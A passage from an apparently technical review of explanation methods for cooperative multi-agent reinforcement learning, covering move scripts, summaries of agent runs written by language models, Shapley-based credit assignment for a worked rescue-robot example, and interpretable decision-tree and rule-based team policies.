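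$$\frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert} \geq 0.25$$

This threshold is low. If all events had equal strength, two runs of four events each would pass with only one event in common, since 1 / (2 × 2) = 0.25. In one StarCraft scenario, the memory reduced 37,647 recorded events to 8,012 distinct ones and the 1,000 runs to 48 stored sequences. A single stored sequence may therefore combine runs that went quite differently.

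In that scenario, four tanks fight four enemies. The method produced this script, and the researchers added the interpretations:

| Time steps | Actions shared by at least two tanks | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | West | Move away from the enemies |
| 4–6 | South, north | Spread out |
| 7–9 | West | Move away from the enemies |
| 10–12 | East | Advance |
| 13–15 | Attack enemy 1 | Concentrate fire |
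| 16–18 | Attack enemy 4 | Concentrate fire |
| 19–25 | Attack enemy 2 | Concentrate fire |
| 25–30 | Attack enemy 3 | Concentrate fire |

A person can read this in a few seconds, and it describes the whole team instead of four separate tanks. Nobody had to define "spread out" as a task beforehand. But that label is the researchers' interpretation of two opposite movements, and the recorded actions don't show their purpose.

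Both the averaging and the threshold of two agents can remove cooperation from the script. Suppose that tank 1 goes north and tank 2 goes south in half of the runs, and they do the reverse in the other half. If the memory has merged these runs, each tank's average is half north and half south, which no longer shows that the tanks always go opposite ways. The same problem arises when separate reports describe two robots that never take the same task.

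The threshold suits teams that cooperate by doing the same thing at the same time. The script included "spread out" because at least two tanks went each way. If the four tanks had gone in four different directions, they would have spread out even more, but the script would have contained nothing for those steps. It would also omit a lone rescue robot putting out a fire. Wai and colleagues assume that all agents are of the same kind and have the same available actions, so the method isn't designed for a team with specialized roles. In another scenario, three identical agents balance a ball on a platform, and the printed script includes intervals with three different movements. The stated threshold can't have produced those entries, because at most one movement can be shared by two of the three agents.

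### What a winning script shows

Apart from collecting ratings from 31 participants, Wai and colleagues tested the explanation by having agents execute it. The agents followed the script instead of their trained policies in ten batches of 1,000 games. The researchers then changed parts of the script to see which moves mattered:

| What the tanks followed | Games won |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 93.7% |
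| Full script | 93.2% |
| Script with "south, north" at step 4 changed to "west, north" | 88.1% |
| Script with "west" at step 8 changed to "north, west" | 69.9% |
| Script without the spreading moves | 19.8% |

The script won 93.2% of games and the original policy won 93.7%, so the script achieved 99.5% of the original policy's performance. The paper's abstract gives this figure as 93%, which is the script's win rate.

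The script won 93% of games, which is good evidence that it contains a sufficient plan for winning, since a vague or badly wrong description would be unlikely to do so well. Few explanation methods have passed such a demanding practical test. The script's details also matter, since altering a single step could lower the win rate by over 20 percentage points.

But the script has no conditions. It specifies an attack on enemy 1 at step 13 wherever that enemy is and whether or not it is still alive. The trained agents choose actions based on their observations, perhaps attacking the nearest enemy or perhaps the weakest. If the enemies start in the same places and behave in much the same way each time, either rule could produce the order 1, 4, 2, 3, and the script would win whichever rule the agents followed. To predict what the tanks will do on a different map, an operator needs to know which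 rule that is.

The choice of scenario therefore matters. The paper doesn't name the scenario used in the execution test, but the altered moves match only the script for the four tanks above, a scenario the researchers rate as low in randomness. They report no execution results for the other three scenarios. One is a longer StarCraft mission, also low in randomness, in which the tanks pass through eight points on a larger map. The other two are the balancing task and a task in which two agents steer through barriers. Both place objects at random, so a script tied to time steps would probably fail even if it described the team's usual movements well. The paper's conclusion nevertheless attributes the 93% to both groups of scenarios.

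The result without the spreading moves shows that the script depends on them, but the trained policy might not. Agents that can react may find another way to the same outcome. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked some of the Hanabi agents' plays, many of those plays reappeared a turn later. To find out whether the policy depends on spreading, the researchers would have to block those moves while the trained agents are playing and let them respond.

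Policies with equal scores can also behave differently. Domènech i Vila and colleagues describe an earlier test with a single agent keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. The original agent succeeded in 78.65% of attempts and the policy rebuilt from its graph in 78.16%, but the correlation between their cart movements was only 0.26, so they apparently kept the pole up in rather different ways. For the tanks, a stricter test would start the enemies in new positions and count how often the script and the policy choose the same action. It would also help to know whether the two lose the same games.

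Even so, execution can expose mistakes that readers would miss, because a sentence may sound convincing while leaving out a step the team needs. A policy graph is a harder test than a script because the rebuilt policy has to react to whatever state it is in. If the rebuilt policy plays well, the chosen features are enough for good play, though the original network may still use other information.

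*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua, 2025) presents PEIM, a method that adds some of the information a script lacks. It displays each agent's recent decisions and the features that influenced them most. In StarCraft battles, the researchers used it to identify individual habits, such as fleeing and selecting targets, and joint ones, such as grouping together and concentrating fire on one enemy. It could help a developer distinguish "attacks the nearest" from "attacks the weakest" if distance and health are among the features. But a feature that influenced one tank's choice doesn't by itself explain why several tanks chose the same target.

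### Summaries written by language models

A person who knows the game usually has to name the patterns. Some researchers now give the recorded runs to a large language model and ask it to describe the behaviour in plain language. The model may recognize a familiar tactic without anyone defining it, but it can also produce a plausible description of something that never happened (a hallucination).

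*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) tested language-model summaries of recorded runs on single agents, not teams. Each agent had to complete a task in a small grid world, such as unlocking a door or avoiding lava. A program turned each observation and action into a sentence, and GPT-4 Turbo received 50 runs of each agent in this form. It wrote ten summaries, and the researchers selected one that was neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

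Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. The researchers compared these with the language model's summaries, giving 1 for a matching point, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. On average, the language model covered 81.4% of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 81.9% of its points. Admoni and colleagues conclude that hallucinations were minimal. But because partial matches received half marks, a score of 81.9% could mean that anywhere from almost none to about 18% of the model's points were unsupported. The experts had also seen only about two minutes of video of each agent, so they may have rejected true statements about rare behaviour or accepted false ones that sounded likely.

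The experts all rejected one statement, "The agent frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles." The agent's recorded actions include moves and turns, but no act of checking. The language model probably inferred the checking because the agent avoided walls. A similar sentence about a team might be "The tanks spread out so that they are harder to hit." Anyone can see from the recorded moves whether the tanks spread out, but the records don't contain a reason for it.

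Readers of a text description of an agent can form beliefs that the text doesn't support. In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text to video clips chosen by the HIGHLIGHTS method, although the text did not make participants significantly better at recognizing which agent it described. One participant took the text as evidence of the agent's "strategies and code", including a rule for solving mazes. The agents had learned their behaviour from reward, and nobody had programmed such a rule.

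*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares different ways of giving a language model information about behaviour. One task involves two rescue robots, an engineer that clears rubble and a medic that treats victims. The robots followed hand-written policies instead of learned ones, so the researchers knew the correct explanation in each case. In some tests the robots put rescue first, and in others they explored the whole building before clearing any rubble.

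Their method first trains a decision tree to imitate a robot's policy. For a given decision, it then takes the conditions along the tree's path to the chosen action and gives these to the language model. If the path contains only checks for unexplored rooms, for example, the model can infer that the robot is exploring and ignoring the rubble. The researchers compared this with giving the model raw sequences of states and actions, or no information about behaviour at all. An expert checked 20 of GPT-4's explanations for each combination. In ambiguous situations, where the robot's next move fitted either strategy, the explanations named the right strategy this often:

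| Information given to the language model | Robots that put rescue first | Robots that explore first |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| Raw states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Nothing about behaviour | 70% | 0% |

Without behaviour data, GPT-4 apparently assumed that rescue robots were trying to rescue people. It was often right about the robots that did so and always wrong about the others. Giving it raw records did not correct this assumption, and Zhang and colleagues also found that raw records sometimes led to more hallucinations than no behaviour data. A language model given a team's logs and asked what the team is doing may therefore describe what people would normally expect such a team to do.

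However, when robots that put rescue first were pursuing a short-term goal, GPT-4 predicted their next action less accurately with the decision path (40% correct) than with the raw records (75%). The samples are small, and the method explains only one robot's decision at a time. A learned policy would add another possible source of error, because the language model receives its conditions from a tree that imitates the policy. If the tree differs from the policy, an explanation that accurately describes the tree can be wrong about the robot.

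*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies language models to recorded runs of several agents, which are also language models. One model first summarizes single runs. A further step searches a batch of these summaries for common strategies, consistent mistakes and new behaviour. The instructions require a short quotation and the run's identifier for each major observation. A developer can then check the observation against the run.

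This makes unsupported statements easier to catch but doesn't rule them out. The quotations come from the summaries of the runs, not from the original records, so a mistake in a summary can reappear with a correct citation. Each citation is also evidence about only one run. A claim that the agents "often" do something would need a count of the runs in which they did it. An ordinary program could provide that count if someone defined the behaviour precisely enough.

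## How much each agent contributed

A script of the moves that won a battle doesn't show whether the team needed all four of its tanks. To find out, someone has to estimate how much each agent contributed to the result. Contribution is easy to confuse with other things people want to know about an agent:

- *Activity* is how much the agent does. A robot can drive around for a whole mission without helping.
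- *Influence* is how much the agent changes what its teammates do. A robot that keeps blocking a doorway has a lot of influence, all of it unwelcome.
- *Blame* is a judgement that the agent, or the people who built or deployed it, should have done something else. It requires a standard of conduct and some idea of what the agent could have known.

Because the team gets only one reward, measures of an agent's contribution compare what the team earned with an estimate of what it would have earned without that agent. The measures differ mainly in how they make this estimate.

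### Shapley's way of dividing a reward

The best-known measure comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to split a joint payout. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, apply it to trained teams. The agents are the players, and the team's reward is the payout. A coalition is any subset of the team, and $v(S)$ is the average reward that coalition $S$ would earn, with $v(\varnothing) = 0$ when nobody is present. In a team $N$ of $n$ agents, agent $i$ receives

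$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

One way to read the formula is that the agents join the team one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for the rise in reward when it joins. The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in $S$ joined before agent $i$.

Shapley's rule is the only one with all four of these properties:

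- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to what the whole team earned.
- *Symmetry*: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- *Dummy*: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- *Linearity*: if the reward is a sum of separate rewards, such as one per task, an agent's share is the sum of its shares in each.

The drawback is the amount of computation, because a team of $n$ agents has $2^n$ coalitions, or 8 for three agents and 1,048,576 for twenty. When the environment or the policies are random, estimating each coalition's average reward also takes many runs.

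### Three tasks, three robots

Suppose each task in the search-and-rescue grid is worth 1. A coalition's reward depends on whether the remaining robots change their behaviour when one is missing. They might adapt, for example through retraining, and complete every task that the rules still allow. Or their policies might be frozen, in which case only the aerial robot would ever fight the fire, and either ground robot would help it with the victim.

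| Robots present | Reward if the others adapt | Reward if policies are frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Aerial | 0 | 0 |
| Ground 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ground 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Aerial, ground 1 | 1 (victim) | 1 (victim) |
| Aerial, ground 2 | 1 (victim) | 1 (victim) |
| Ground 1, ground 2 | 2 (obstacle, fire) | 1 (obstacle) |
| All three | 3 | 3 |

With three robots, the formula gives a weight of 1/3 to joining first, 1/3 to joining last, and 1/6 to joining second after each of the two teammates. If the others adapt, the aerial robot adds 0 when it joins first, 1 when it joins after either ground robot, and 1 when it joins last:

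$$\phi_{\text{aerial}} = \tfrac13 \cdot 0 + \tfrac16 \cdot 1 + \tfrac16 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 = \tfrac23$$

Ground robot 1 adds 0 when it joins first, 1 after the aerial robot, 2 after ground robot 2, and 2 when it joins last:

$$\phi_{\text{ground 1}} = \tfrac13 \cdot 0 + \tfrac16 \cdot 1 + \tfrac16 \cdot 2 + \tfrac13 \cdot 2 = \tfrac76$$

Ground robot 2 also gets 7/6, and the three shares add up to 3. If the policies are frozen, each robot adds 2 when it joins last, and each robot's share is 1.

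Linearity makes it possible to trace these figures back to the tasks:

| Task | Aerial | Ground 1 | Ground 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Obstacle | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fire, if any robot would fight it | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fire, if only the aerial robot would | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the task chart from the rescue mission, the aerial robot puts out the fire, but nobody can reach the fire until both ground robots are there to clear the way. Either ground robot could then put it out, so if one of them would do so in the aerial robot's absence, the aerial robot gets no credit. If neither would, the aerial robot gets only a third of the credit, because it still needs the other two to reach the fire.

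The frozen policies might be even less flexible. Suppose ground robot 2 is the only one that ever accompanies the aerial robot, as in the chart. The aerial robot and ground robot 1 then earn nothing as a pair, and the shares become 5/6 for each of them and 4/3 for ground robot 2. All these divisions fit the same recorded run and differ only in what the robots would have done in situations that didn't arise.

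A method that needs less computation is to remove one robot at a time and measure how much reward the team loses. If the others adapt, removing the aerial robot loses 1, and removing either one of the ground robots loses 2. These losses add up to 5, although the team earned only 3, because the obstacle and the fire each count in full for both ground robots. The total can also be too low when agents can replace each other. If two robots stand beside a fire that either could put out alone, removing one of them loses no reward, so both score 0 even though the fire gets put out. Shapley's rule gives each of them half the reward for the fire.

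### Absent, idle, random or replaced

Shapley's properties guarantee a consistent division once the coalition values are known. They don't determine what happens to a missing agent, and each way of leaving one out can distort the result:

| The missing agent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Is absent from the environment | Its teammates may never have trained without it, and few simulators allow removal |
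| Stays but does nothing | It can block others and still appears in their observations |
| Acts at random | It can do damage that an absent agent would not do |
| Uses a teammate's behaviour | The result depends on which teammate it copies |

Frozen teammates cause a problem in every row. If ground robot 1 disappears, ground robot 2 might wait beside the obstacle indefinitely, because in training a partner always came. It would also not help with the victim, so the aerial robot and ground robot 2 would earn 0 as a pair. Ground robot 1 would get a higher score for a rescue it had no part in. The score would partly measure how badly its teammate's policy performs in an unfamiliar situation.

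Retraining every coalition avoids this problem, but three robots have seven non-empty coalitions, and twenty have over a million. Retraining also measures what another team could achieve rather than what this team would lose, because a retrained pair may have different conventions from the original three.

Heuillet and colleagues compared three of these options: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying the actions of a randomly chosen teammate. One test environment was Harvest, in which agents gather apples but must not strip a tree bare, because a bare tree stops producing. The scores under "do nothing" and "copy a teammate" differed by an average of 73.1 reward units, while those under "act at random" and "copy a teammate" differed by only 20.5. The team of six earned about 450, so if the shares add up to that total, the average share is 75 and the larger gap is nearly as big. The researchers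 explain that stand-ins that keep moving, at random or by copying, can destroy trees, which lowers everyone's harvest. They consider doing nothing the most faithful option where an environment offers it.

That recommendation suits an orchard with plenty of room. In the narrow corridor from the earlier example, a robot that stops halfway blocks its partner. A robot that merely drives out of the way would then get credit for the whole crossing, although the partner could have crossed just as well without it.

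### Sampling coalitions

The number of coalitions doubles with each added agent, so Heuillet and colleagues sample them instead of evaluating every one. They repeatedly draw a random coalition, run one episode with agent $i$ in it and another without, and record the difference in reward. Agent $i$'s score is the average of $M$ such differences. With five agents in Harvest and $M = 1{,}000$, this took about ten hours on a six-core processor. They say the cost depends only on $M$, but by their own count the method needs $2Mn$ episodes, so the cost also grows in proportion to the number of agents, $n$.

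The odds of drawing each coalition also matter, but the paper specifies only "a random subset". If the four possible sets of teammates for each rescue robot were equally likely, the aerial robot would get 3/4 and each ground robot 5/4. These add up to 3.25, more than the team earned. To estimate Shapley values, the sampling has to use the weights in the formula.

In a game where three predators chase a faster prey, the sampled values were within 5% of the exact ones on average, so any such error was small. When the researchers gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, the fastest caught the prey most often and got the highest score. This is a reasonable check, but a count of catches would have produced the same ranking. A more useful test would include a predator that drives the prey towards its teammates but rarely catches it, because a count of catches would miss its contribution.

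Harvest provided a better test. One of the six agents had a score close to zero, while the other five had similar, much higher scores. In recordings, that agent wandered around without picking any apples and sometimes bumped into the edge of the map. When the researchers removed it from the environment, the team's reward stayed at about 450, as expected from its low score, and the other agents' scores hardly changed. For a developer looking for a lazy agent, this correct prediction is more convincing than agreement with another measure.

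The researchers acknowledge that the method can't explain a single episode or action. The scores are averages over many runs, so an operator can't use them to find out which agents mattered in a mission that has just failed.

### One idle step

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, reduce the cost further. At each step, their program copies the environment once for each agent. In agent $i$'s copy, that agent does nothing for one step while its teammates act as usual. The program records the difference in reward, discards the copy, and continues the real run. Agent importance is the average difference over $T$ steps:

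$$\text{importance}_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r^t - r^t_{-i}\right)$$

Here $r^t$ is the team's actual reward at step $t$, and $r^t_{-i}$ is its reward in the copy where agent $i$ is idle. The method considers only the full team with one agent idle, so it needs $n$ comparisons per step instead of $2^n$ coalition values. The researchers measured how long one step took in a foraging game:

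| Agents | Coalitions | No measure | Agent importance | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.002 s | 0.007 s | 0.008 s |
| 4 | 16 | 0.002 s | 0.012 s | 0.031 s |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.004 s | 0.039 s | 3.5 s |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.009 s | 0.17 s | 2.2 hours |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 0.040 s | 1.7 s | Not completed |

For teams of two to four agents, the correlation between agent importance and Shapley values was 0.96 or 0.97. In another test, three foragers had fixed skill levels of 1, 2 and 3, and agent importance ranked them in that order.

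These results support ignoring smaller coalitions, at least in small teams. They provide less support for looking only one step ahead, because the Shapley values used for comparison were apparently also computed step by step. In the rescue grid, reward arrives only when a task is finished. A robot loses the reward in its copy of the environment if it stands idle at that moment, but not if it stands idle on the way there. The measure therefore credits only the robots taking part when the reward arrives. For the plan in the task chart, the aerial robot gets 1 for the victim and 1 for the fire, ground robot 2 gets 1 for the victim and 1 for the obstacle, and ground robot 1 gets 1 for the obstacle. Clearing the way to the fire earns no additional credit.

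The same rescue team can therefore have any of these scores:

| Measure | Aerial | Ground 1 | Ground 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, others adapt | 2/3 | 7/6 | 7/6 | 3 |
| Shapley, only the aerial robot fights the fire | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley, and only ground robot 2 helps with the victim | 5/6 | 5/6 | 4/3 | 3 |
| Removing one robot, others adapt | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| One idle step, added up over the run | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

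The aerial robot ranks last when the other agents adapt and joint first when contribution is measured only one step ahead, although all of these figures are calculated correctly.

Mahjoub and colleagues also used agent importance to investigate why MAA2C scored higher than MAPPO in the foraging game. MAPPO, which limits how far a policy can change in one update, usually performs better than the simpler MAA2C. In the run they examined, importance was more evenly spread among the MAA2C agents than among the MAPPO agents. They suggest that MAA2C had learned to treat all agents as equally important, which helps when skill levels are reshuffled in every episode.

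The explanation is plausible for a game in which every agent should contribute equally on average. But the results shown come from a single training run, because identical agents can take on different roles in different runs and averaging would hide those roles. Equal contributions also aren't always desirable. In one battle scenario tested, the best known strategy sacrifices some soldiers early, and those soldiers can't contribute for the rest of the episode, so training for equal contributions would make the team worse.

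### Learning which actions can be random

An average over many runs can't show which agents matter at a particular moment. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* proposes EMAI, a method that scores each agent's importance at every step. The method defines an agent as important if replacing its actions with random ones would change the team's reward a lot.

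Trying every combination of agents and steps would take too long, so EMAI trains a second team to choose the replacements. Each agent gets a "masking agent", which sees the same observation and decides whether to keep the agent's action or replace it with a random one. Training leaves the original policies unchanged and rewards the masking agents for replacing as many actions as possible while keeping the team's total reward close to its original level, which the researchers estimate from 500 games. If a masking agent is unlikely to replace an action, that action probably matters.

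The researchers tested EMAI on three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. At each step, they randomized the action of the agent with the highest EMAI score and measured how much the team's reward changed. They divided this by the change from randomizing the action of an agent picked by chance. Suppose a team normally earns 20, but earns 17 when the randomized agent is picked by chance and 14 when it is the agent with the highest EMAI score. The ratio is 6 / 3 = 2. On this measure, EMAI performed 11% to 118% better than three earlier methods.

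The test uses the same kind of randomization that defines importance, so it shows that the masking agents learned what they were trained to find, but not whether acting at random is a sensible stand-in for making no contribution. Two further tests are more independent. In one, the researchers disturbed the observations of the highest-scoring agent instead of randomizing its action. In a battle of 27 marines against 30, this reduced the team's reward by 1.41 when EMAI picked the agent, and by 0.35 to 0.48 when the other methods did. In the other test, they replaced the selected agent's action with one recorded in a similar situation during a successful game. In a football counterattack, this raised the reward by 1.44 when EMAI selected the agent, and by at most 0.07 when the other methods did.

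Interchangeable agents cause a difficulty here too. If either of two robots beside a fire could put it out, the masking agents do best by randomizing one robot's actions and not the other's. One robot then appears vital and the other useless. Another difficulty is that the definition counts changes in either direction, so an agent that gets in the way is also "important" if random actions would improve the result.

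Still, the scores can help a viewer follow a recording. In the football counterattack, EMAI first marked the player carrying the ball, then the teammate running to receive the pass, and finally the one who took the shot. In a study of 36 people who watched such recordings, 75% thought EMAI's markings matched human intuition better than those of the other methods. The study doesn't report whether the markings helped them predict the team's behaviour.

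In the preprint *MAGIC-MASK*, Maliha and Hougen (2025) look for the moments that matter and have agents share what they find. Each agent's network outputs a number $m$ for every state. The agent follows its policy if $m$ is above 0.5 and acts at random otherwise. To save time, agents exchange lists of the states they have already tested. They report better results than earlier methods in environments that include highway driving and football.

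The training rule is hard to assess from the formula that the preprint prints:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}\left(\mathbb{E}[m],\, 0.5\right)$$

This loss pushes the average output towards 0.5 and contains no term for the reward. A network that outputs exactly 0.5 in every state would achieve a loss of zero, but it would randomize every action and identify no important moments. The method depends entirely on an additional term for preserving the reward, which appears in the accompanying algorithm without a formula. MAGIC-MASK also updates the agents' policies while it trains the masks, so the policy it explains is still changing. EMAI is the safer choice for explaining a team that has finished training.

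### What the team adds

The rescue robots complete three tasks together, though none of them can complete a task alone. Some researchers try to measure this surplus directly. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025), a single-author preprint, combines Shapley values with a causal model of the team and adds a "synergy index" for effects beyond individual contributions. It reports index values of up to 0.461 in cooperative tasks.

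A figure like this means little without its baseline. For the rescue team, the surplus over what the robots earn alone is 3 − 0 = 3. The surplus over the summed losses from removing each robot in turn is 3 − 5 = −2, which would suggest that the robots get in each other's way. The surplus over their Shapley values is always zero, by the efficiency property. Synergy scores are therefore comparable between teams only if they use the same definition.

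The preprint also cites a mean attribution of 5.07, with a standard deviation below 0.05, as evidence that its attributions are accurate. The small deviation suggests that the calculation gives similar results when repeated. Checking accuracy would require comparing the attributions with known contributions, such as the foragers' fixed skill levels, or with the effect of actually removing an agent, such as the sixth apple picker.

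### Effects that pass through teammates

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) shows that even a correct answer about how much one action mattered can give people the wrong impression. In its example, an AI system recommends treatment C for a patient with sepsis, a clinician accepts it, and the patient does badly. Had the system recommended treatment E, the patient would have recovered. This does not prove that E was the better treatment, because the clinician might have rejected E and chosen a third treatment that saved the patient.

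To separate these possibilities, the researchers compare three versions of events:

1. The system recommends E, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
2. The system recommends C, as it actually did.
3. The system recommends C and keeps to its actual later actions, but the clinician acts as in the first version.

If the patient recovers in the third version, the clinician's response was enough to produce the better outcome. The agent-specific effect is the difference in the probability of an outcome between the third version and what actually happened. Influence, by contrast, is only how much one agent changes another's behaviour. A recommendation might change everything the clinician does without changing whether the patient recovers.

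The researchers tested the measure in a simulation in which an AI system and a clinician have 20 rounds to keep a patient alive. In failed runs, they looked for single actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Even when the clinician had fairly high trust in the system, close to 40% of the system's actions of this kind had an effect of more than 75 points through the clinician alone. This effect shrank as trust grew, because a clinician who trusts the system overrides it less often.

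A rescue team has the same problem. Suppose the aerial robot searched the north and the fire kept burning, but the fire would have been put out if the robot had searched the south. The aerial robot might have found the fire itself, or a ground robot might have followed it south and found the fire. A developer who wants to fix the fault needs to know which, because in the second case changing the ground robot's search might be enough.

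The calculation estimates what would have happened in one particular run, with the same luck. Recordings alone aren't enough to determine this, so the researchers' proof also assumes that each variable responds to chance in a consistent direction, along a known ordering of its possible values. When they deliberately used a wrong ordering in a simpler environment, the estimates were sometimes far off.

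Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that methods for assigning responsibility could build on their measure, which does not assign blame by itself. If ground robot 1 never came to the obstacle because its sensors couldn't detect the obstacle from its position, its absence may have caused the whole failure. Yet no better policy could have made the robot respond to an obstacle it had no information about. The fault might lie with the sensors, with a teammate that had the information and didn't pass it on, or with the person who sent three robots to a site that needed four.

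### From a score to a reason

Telling an operator that ground robot 1 has a contribution of 7/6 does not explain why the fire is still burning. The coalition values used to calculate that number are more useful because they support a sentence such as "Without ground robot 1, the others could still rescue the victim, but they could not clear the obstacle or reach the fire." The operator can act on this comparison between what happened and a stated alternative, but it does not explain why ground robot 1 went where it did.

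For other questions a score may be exactly what is needed, as long as it makes the right comparison:

| What someone wants to know | A suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| What will we lose if this robot breaks down now? | Remove it and leave the other policies as they are |
| Could two robots do the whole job? | Remove it and retrain the others |
| Is one robot doing nothing useful? | Test it in many coalitions, then run the team without it |
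| Which robot should I watch at this moment? | Randomize each robot's next actions |
| Would a different action have saved the mission? | Change that action and trace the effect through each teammate |

Averages can also hide how a team works. If the two ground robots swap roles from run to run, they get the same score as two robots that share every job equally. A standby robot that acts only when another breaks down will score zero on any measure based on removing one robot at a time, but an operator who removed it because of that score would have no replacement at the next breakdown. Shapley's rule gives the standby credit because some coalitions lack the robot it would replace.

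## Policies built to be readable

Researchers can make the policy itself readable, which avoids relying on a separate description of it. Contribution scores, task charts and scripts of moves are all separate descriptions, and each can be inaccurate.

A policy built to be readable can look identical to a readable copy of an opaque policy. Saulières calls such a copy a surrogate model, an interpretable substitute that people study to understand the agent. The difference is which policy the robots run. If they run a decision tree derived from a neural network, the tree accurately describes how they choose actions, however badly it imitates the network, and imitation errors only reduce performance. But if they still run the network, those errors make the explanation false.

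### Decision trees grown together

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests, each comparing one feature of the agent's observation with a cutoff. A test might check whether a landmark is more than half a metre to the left. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which specifies an action. *SPOT* (2025) points out that a person can follow a small tree by hand and understand each test separately. A tree two tests deep has at most 4 leaves, and one six tests deep has at most 64. The tree doesn't show why training produced those cutoffs or what an action is supposed to achieve later.

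*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER, a single-agent method, to teams. VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate an "expert", a neural network that has already learned the task. It lets the current tree act, records the situations the tree gets into, and looks up the expert's action in each. It then trains a new tree on these examples, with more weight on situations where a wrong action would harm performance most, and repeats the cycle. The examples come from the tree's own situations because a tree that makes mistakes ends up in places the expert never visits.

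The simpler team version, IVIPER, does this for one agent at a time while the teammates remain neural experts. A shallow tree can't copy all of its expert's behaviour, and IVIPER determines what each tree leaves out without accounting for the mistakes the other trees will make. Suppose each of two trees matches its expert in 80% of situations, and the task needs both to be right. The pair is right 80% of the time if the trees fail in the same situations, but only 60% of the time if their failures never overlap.

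MAVIPER grows the trees together, adding one level to each agent's tree in turn. Before adding a test, it predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each recorded situation, and discards situations in which too few agents would match their experts. This reserves the limited number of tests for situations that the team can handle jointly. MAVIPER also changes the weights to reflect how much an agent's worst action would reduce its expected return, averaged over what the others might do.

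In one test game, two defenders have to cover two targets at once, while an adversary tries to reach the true target without knowing which one it is. Using trees four tests deep against a range of opponents, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33% of episodes and MAVIPER's in 77%. This may be because each MAVIPER defender's tree mostly tested the position of a different target, whereas both IVIPER defenders' trees mostly tested the position of the true one. The IVIPER defenders' shared focus left the decoy uncovered and made it easier for the adversary to guess which target was real.

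MAVIPER also did best at every depth in a fully cooperative game, where three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. In a chase between two predators and two prey, its lead over IVIPER was significant in only two of the settings tested.

*Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) followed with HYDRAVIPER, which divides a larger team into groups and trains each group's trees jointly. The paper reports that HYDRAVIPER reaches performance comparable to that of MAVIPER, and even of neural experts, in less time than IVIPER needs. Its largest test had seven agents controlling traffic signals, apparently the largest coordinated team with interpretable policies at that point, though real road networks have many more signals.

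### Readable copies made afterwards

*MARLeME* (Kazhdan, Shams and Liò, 2020) builds rule-based copies of three learned "takers" that try to win the ball from four programmed "keepers" in simulated football. The researchers first wrote a list of candidate rules, or arguments. One recommends tackling the ball holder if the taker is the closest. Others recommend marking a particular keeper, for example because that keeper is open. Each taker has 17 rules about its own actions. For each recorded moment, the program compares the rules that recommended the taker's actual action with the applicable rules that recommended something else. It ranks the rules by these comparisons, and the copy follows the higher-ranked rule when two conflict.

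Tackling came first for all three takers. The next four rules for taker 2 all concerned keeper 3, those for taker 3 all concerned keeper 4, and those for taker 1 concerned keepers 2 and 3. A reader can see a plausible division of labour in which one taker goes for the ball while the others mark distant keepers.

The copies matched 86%, 68% and 84% of the original takers' actions. Kazhdan and colleagues give no figure for the team as a whole. If the mismatches were independent, all three copies would match at once about 49% of the time. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 38% to 68%. The researchers also wrote into the copies a rule that two arguments conflict if they recommend the same action to different takers, so the copies tend to avoid duplicating each other's work. The original takers learned independently and may have had no such tendency.

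Rules can look sensible and still cover little of what a policy does. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) searched for logical rules that fit the recorded behaviour of two cooperating warehouse agents. One rule makes an agent turn right when it is carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point lies to the east. But at the end of training, the rules together accounted for almost 30% of the agents' actions at best. When the researchers scrambled each feature in turn, the position of other agents made the least difference, and they suggest it could probably be dropped. However, rules that miss most of the actions are weak evidence about what the policy uses. Information about a partner did matter in one of the Overcooked kitchens, where the policies rebuilt from policy graphs did well only when the graphs included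 the partner's direction.

The same paper has a more convincing result from a game much like the one with two defenders. The defenders' rules differed from each other nearly as much as they differed from the adversary's. Veronese and colleagues think the defenders had probably learned complementary strategies, such as covering different landmarks.

### Policies that pass through named quantities

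The concept bottleneck policy of Grupen and colleagues divides an agent's network into two parts. The first part, $f_i$, turns the observation into estimates of quantities that people can name, such as a teammate's position. The second chooses the action from those estimates alone:

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) = \pi_i^{\text{act}}\big(a_i \mid f_i(o_i)\big)$$

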